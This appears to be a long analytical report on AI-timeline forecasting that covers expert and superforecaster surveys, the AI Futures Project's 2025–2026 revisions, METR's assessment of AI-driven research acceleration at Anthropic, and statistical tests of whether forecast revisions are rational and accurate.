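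Over four months of argument, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so it did not settle which group to trust.

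The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, the institute asked directly about AGI, this time defined as either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The definitions differ, but some answers are hard to reconcile under any definition. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072.

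### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Many are people a government might consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at frontier companies. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

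Of the 4,013 people on the four groups' recruitment lists, 280 (about 7%) had completed at least one survey, a lower rate than in AI Impacts' surveys. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to recruit, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can correct for recorded traits, such as a person's field, but not for unrecorded ones, such as an unusual enthusiasm for forecasting.

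LEAP takes more effort to answer than most surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the institute ties pay to accuracy on questions with checkable answers. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, which include economists and industry staff. Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. About half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half came from each person's own uncertainty.

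Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. In Wave 1, the institute had asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans.

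Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who chose level 8 as the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in Wave 1 to level 8 nine months later.

Newcomers cannot have caused this change, so it is better evidence that people revised their views than anything on Metaculus or in surveys that draw a new sample each time. But the change is small. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% became more impressed by more than one level and 11% became less impressed by more than one level.

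*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's report, gives AGI dates from the same wave, Wave 8. The institute had not asked the panel for an AGI date before, so there is no earlier one for comparison. The experts' median was 2050, conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which they gave an 80% chance. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a slightly earlier median, 2047. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

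The closest earlier comparison is the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. In 2026, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The superforecasters' dates have probably moved earlier, since they now give an earlier year for what looks like a harder test. The 13-year difference overstates the change in one respect, because the 2047 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not recognise AGI before 2100. We can infer very little from the experts' apparent move from 2046 to 2050, because the two groups of experts came from different fields and the newer definition could easily account for the four-year difference.

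The institute reported no updated AGI date from Wave 9 or Wave 10. Wave 9 covered major risks from AI (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), and Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, covered possible benefits.

### Predicting what the panel will say

A dispute over a Wave 1 question affects how to read several of LEAP's results. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

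The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. As titotal pointed out, the answers are forecasts of how votes will divide, which can differ a lot from the chance of rapid progress.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, so her honest answer to the institute's question is 13 points higher than her own probability. That answer is best under squared error, the scoring rule LEAP used. Under a rule based on the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

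Few panelists probably did this calculation during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. So some answers are probably vote shares and others ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now tell which are which.

The institute accepted the correction and changed three passages in the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result against which to score forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that even a stubborn panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens provides useful information, because that person can still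 predict how the others will vote. He also argued that the error did not affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but noted that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. His proposed remedy was to ask panelists for their own probability first and then add a question about the panel that the institute could score. That seems right, since the answer to the second question is hard to interpret without the first.

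Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario assumes substantial progress, which the new wording does not address. The scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, about 18 months before Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable household robot. Panelists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose, and describing so much progress as "slow" may have raised their other answers too.

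The AGI question in Wave 8 has a milder version of the voting problem. It does ask for a probability, but the event is still a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists. An expert who is 87% sure that AGI will exist by 2100, and 92% sure that the panel would recognise it, should answer 80% if she sees no chance of the panel wrongly declaring that AGI exists.

In Waves 9 and 10, panelists instead forecast what would happen if progress were slow or rapid. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. These forecasts avoid the voting problem because nobody has to predict which scenario the panel will choose. But calculating a single overall risk would require the probability of each scenario, which the 23% and 28% from Wave 1 do not measure.

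## How new evidence of AI progress moved forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project gives reasons each time it revises its forecasts, so its record is a better guide to how new evidence changes forecasts than a Metaculus median, which can move by a year without explanation. Since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the group has revised its dates four times, once later and three times earlier. The table shows the median dates that two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave for the full automation of coding.

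| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New measurements and changed settings |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

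The last row is for a harder milestone, since an SAR must do all of AI research, including the coding. Even so, Lifland now expects an SAR at least two years before the date he gave in August for coding alone.

Forecasters may change a date because of new events or because they calculate it differently. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows the effect of new data alone. With Davidson's original settings, its forecast for AGI was 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the same model with updated figures gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's own revisions usually have both causes.

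### How a time horizon becomes a date

Until August 2026, the group's coding forecasts relied mainly on time horizons measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and ranked them by how long they take skilled people. The tasks range from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length it completes four times out of five.

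METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. A forecaster can turn a trend like this into a date with three numbers: the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding. If the current 80% horizon is one hour, reaching one working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, and three working years takes about 12.5. The table shows how long these doublings would take at two doubling times.

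| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One working year | 60 months | 44 months |

The AI Futures Project's model starts from this calculation but allows the trend to speed up or slow down. It converts the required horizon into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and simulates how quickly a leading company reaches it. Shortages of chips, money or energy can slow the company down, while help from its own AI can speed it up. The model also allows each doubling to be easier than the last. The AI Futures Project argues that this must happen eventually, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The group runs the simulation many times with different settings, and the arrival dates form the forecast distribution.

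After the coding stage, the model simulates improvement in AI's research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI becomes an SAR when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

The required horizon is the least certain of the three numbers. The group doubts that anyone knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The current horizon has also become harder to measure. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been a statistical artefact. When METR first published the measure, Second Thoughts objected to the whole inference, arguing that the study provided little evidence about AGI and that what it did provide counted against the most aggressive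 forecasts.

### Later in December 2025

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028 at its median settings. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement that predicted 2032. The group attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said this had moved its views more than any new evidence had. It now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

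The forecasters combined the model's output with their own judgment. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April, choosing 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. Kokotajlo's intuition was that full coding automation was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

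Most of the change between the old scenario's mode and the new model's output came from the forecasters' calculations. Newspapers that compared the two in January 2026 invited readers to conclude that AI progress had disappointed the forecasters. Lifland's own median for coding had moved by about two and a half years.

### Earlier in April and August 2026

In April, the group reversed much of the December shift. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's coding median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved earlier by about a year and a half.

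Kokotajlo and Lifland gave two main reasons for moving their forecasts earlier. First, time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Second, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

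The table of doubling times roughly shows how much each change mattered. Lowering the requirement from three working years to one and cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 25 months, about 19 of them from the faster doubling and 6 from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's median moved less, by about a year and a half, because his model includes much more than this calculation.

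The faster doubling was only partly new evidence of progress. New models had continued the fast trend, but METR had also changed its test. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new version, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which greatly raised its estimates of how fast past progress had been. The analysis put the current rate at a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old estimate. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

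By August, the group wanted methods that depended less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two. Their favourite used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at companies trying to build AGI. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

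Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift required for an automated coder at 20. That makes the wait 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required time horizon, but the answer depends heavily on the current uplift, which is uncertain.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date of full coding automation |
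|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The lowest figure comes from a METR experiment with software developers, which found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. In a February update, METR (2026) said its estimate was probably too low. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, and the experiment was missing tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

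The highest figure is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and it may be too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey behind that report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

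Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months was also a compromise. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong recent model, then gave some weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The other addition was revenue, which provides evidence from outside the benchmarks because companies pay for AI that is useful to them. The group had already tried a crude version in December, extrapolating from frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, which was multiplying by 4.1 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But fast-growing industries eventually level off, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI or to an automated coder.

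All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The same people chose the endpoints for each method, though, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The August revision moved the medians by only about half a year and left the distributions very wide. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would come after October 2070, even if companies moved as fast as the technology allowed.

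### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, moved the group most. Earlier evidence about the pace of work inside AI companies had come mainly from the companies themselves. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and saw results from unreleased models. It also saw data on training, computing power, staffing and code, and interviewed about 15 key employees, though Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

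METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two years.

Based on the index and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

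The unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic had previously estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend line, which makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old speed. The public models alone could have supported that explanation.

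METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although it stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. AI was still mainly assisting human researchers, and METR saw only early signs that models working on their own would soon contribute more.

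Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. An engineer who writes code in half the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

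In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to try to estimate the effect of coding agents on researchers' output. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

METR's main caveat is that the index's tasks are well specified and easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate improvement at messier work. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the original index, had found an earlier acceleration around the release of reasoning models in 2024 and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks with harder-to-verify answers. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make the recent rate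 look faster. But the acceleration could grow if AI takes over more of the research.

METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that looked likely to stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published material supports the benchmark estimate better than the 80% share, for which Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details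 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Forecasters outside the company had therefore previously had reason to expect less acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

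### How far a surprise should move a forecast

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Observing something they thought so unlikely can lead forecasters to change their forecasts a great deal.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI research is close to automating itself ("fast") and a 90% chance that that point is many years away ("slow"). She then sees a report of a large acceleration, which she thinks had a 30% chance of appearing under "fast" and a 1% chance under "slow".

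| Hypothesis | Chance before | Chance of such a report | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 77% |
| Slow | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 23% |

The products add up to 3.9%, the chance she would have given in advance to seeing such a report. "Fast" accounts for 3.0 of those 3.9 points, so by Bayes' rule its probability rises to about 77%. The report was unlikely under both hypotheses, but it was 30 times as likely under "fast" as under "slow".

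Suppose she gives an SAR an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under "fast" and a 5% chance under "slow". Her overall estimate rises from 12.5% before the report to about 63% after it. The report alone has moved her median from a later year into 2027, although her estimates under each hypothesis have not changed.

The result in this example depends most on the 1%, her chance of seeing the *report* in a slow world, which includes the chance that the report is wrong. Suppose she thinks an unrepresentative index, an unusually slow baseline or a misjudged share for AI would produce such a report 10% of the time even in a slow world. Her probability of "fast" then rises only to 25%, and her probability of an SAR by the end of 2027 only to about 24%. Two careful people can therefore start with the same prior odds, read the same report and differ by almost 40 percentage points on the chance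 of an SAR by that date.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR published its study. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is close to the original rate plus 80% of the extra 0.9. This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of that scenario's pace.

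They used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point gained on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
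| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any speedup in progress from further automation, so their dates could be too late. The estimate from staff reports could be too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The last method applies the invented example's reasoning to thousands of possible futures instead of two. The group kept its existing model, discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at when an SAR arrived in the rest. When it also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

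Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right. But an observation with less than a 4% chance is also a sign that the model may be wrong, and filtering cannot produce a future that the model never simulated. The forecasters recognised this and looked for faults in their model, but reached no firm conclusion. The December 2025 revision had moved the dates later mainly because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. That assumption is especially suspect, because METR's estimate suggests that the speed-up arrived early.

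The methods also overlap. Several rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and from a period of about a year, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be. Still, new evidence drove the November revision far more than the December one, and the model's settings did not need to change for the forecast to move.

### Why other forecasters moved by different amounts

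Mowshowitz found METR's results alarming but made only minor changes to his forecast. He had already made the major ones because he thought the companies' own statements and the visible pace of progress indicated the same thing. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so METR's estimate of 1.9 was little news to anyone who already expected 1.5. Mowshowitz was more surprised that the results surprised others, including METR's own team and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong, or that research could run into bottlenecks.

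Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a stronger conclusion. Better models speed up research, which brings still better models sooner, and she wrote that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Her argument depends on the feedback continuing, and METR's search for bottlenecks was the least settled part of its work.

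Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, changed his assessment during the year. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had argued that it was too soon to tell, for three reasons. Claude Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have produced it. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, but might slow now that the company had caught up with OpenAI. AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. METR's study bears on the first doubt, because it added several newer models and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd then extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

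Others can reasonably change their forecasts much less. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the estimates, and its range of 1.3 to 3 includes speed-ups close to what Greenblatt had expected. Understanding AI's objection to time horizons also applies to Anthropic's index, since both measure success at self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. Someone who thinks superintelligence depends mainly on abilities that such tasks do not test would expect rapid gains on the index whether superintelligence was near or far. In the invented example, that person would consider the report almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so their probability for "fast" would stay close to 10%.

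## Whether the revisions are rational and the forecasts accurate

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. Forecasters who keep revising in one direction can be criticized for not making the full change the first time. That criticism is based on a sound rule of probability, but the rule applies to the chance of arrival by a fixed year, not to the median date that most published timelines lead with.

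### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 but is sure that she will raise her estimate to 40% after seeing next month's models. She already has reason to say 40% today. In general, her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

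The rule is about the average revision, so she may still know which direction is more likely. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, a constant hazard rate of 5%. At the end of 2026, she puts the chance that it arrives by the end of 2040 at 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51.2%. A year later, there is a 5% chance that it has arrived and her estimate is 100%, and a 95% chance that it hasn't and her estimate is 48.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 48.7%, which is still 51.2%. She can be 95% sure that her next revision will be downward, but the average revision is zero because an upward one would be 19 times as large.

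Her median date, by contrast, moves back a year with each year that passes without superintelligence. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the median is always about 13.5 years away.

| If nothing has happened by the end of | Chance of arrival by the end of 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51% | Mid-2040 |
| 2031 | 37% | Mid-2045 |
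| 2036 | 19% | Mid-2050 |
| 2039 | 5% | Mid-2053 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks that superintelligence, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median arrival date stays about 14 years away for as long as it doesn't arrive. That date also moves later on average, because a 95% chance of moving one year later outweighs a 5% chance of moving about 13 years earlier. She can't correct for this by naming a later date now, since that date would no longer be her median.

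According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Predicting the same wait year after year isn't necessarily an error, but it would be odd for someone who thinks progress accumulates. That person should expect the chance of arrival in any given year, if it hasn't happened yet, to rise and the wait to shrink. The predictions came from different people, so they show little about whether any one person revised badly. Another finding cast more doubt on the forecasts' accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

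### Testing a record of revisions

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale rule into a test that doesn't require a view on what the forecaster should have believed. They compare movement, which is the sum of the squared revisions, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so revisions should, on average, bring the forecaster closer to certainty.

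Two coin tosses show why. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. The other half, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

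Now take a forecaster whose probability of superintelligence by some fixed year goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0 |

A rational forecaster could easily move from 20% to 80% on a question, which is a large change of mind but leaves her exactly as unsure as when she started. If her probabilities are sound, 80% of the events she comes to rate at 80% will happen. At most a quarter of the events she first rated at 20% can therefore reach 80%, because otherwise more than 20% of them would happen. One such rise is about as surprising as getting two heads in a row. The chance of seeing the same rise on all ten of ten unrelated questions would be about one in a million.

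The result for a single path can also depend on how the question resolves. If superintelligence then arrives and she moves to 1, total movement and the total fall in uncertainty are both 0.16, a perfect match. If the year passes without it and she drops to 0, movement is 0.76 against the same 0.16. A forecaster who moves steadily to the right answer passes, so this is a poor test for the complaint about one-way revisions. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests will be better at detecting drift towards one outcome. Theirs is good at detecting people who overreact, or who forget what they already knew and slide back towards 50%. A simpler check for drift is to average the signed revisions over many unrelated questions and see whether the result is close to zero.

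The forecasting questions have to be unrelated, which is the main difficulty for superintelligence. A hundred forecasters who all go from 20% to 80% have read the same news about the same event, so their revisions provide little more evidence than one forecaster's would.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. On Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

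The test can't judge a series of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a person reports only a changing expected value, without the spread around it, no sequence is too erratic to be rational, because some possible world makes that sequence likely. Their proof concerns averages, but medians are no easier to judge. The AI Futures Project's three moves in 2026 therefore don't show that it revised its forecasts irrationally. If its members had privately expected the third move when they made the second, there would have been reason to question whether their revisions were rational.

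### How forecasts have scored

A forecaster can revise a forecast rationally and still be wrong, so accuracy has to be checked separately, against what happened. Superintelligence has not arrived, so all the accuracy scores come from forecasts of nearer-term events.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an early check on accuracy, compared the milestones that researchers had forecast in the 2016 survey with what AI could do about six years later. It concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right".

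Later checks have mostly found that forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had resolved. For four questions about AI, it reported the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
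|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

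The institute's newer panel, LEAP, made the same mistake on AI benchmarks. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. In spring 2026, the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all expected the 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. By the time the survey closed, it had already passed three hours.

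Epoch AI examined a group that did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of the publication AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance fast. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
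|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
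| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some forecasters also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the actual result. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did, which is fairly close to 80%, but on revenue only 58% did.

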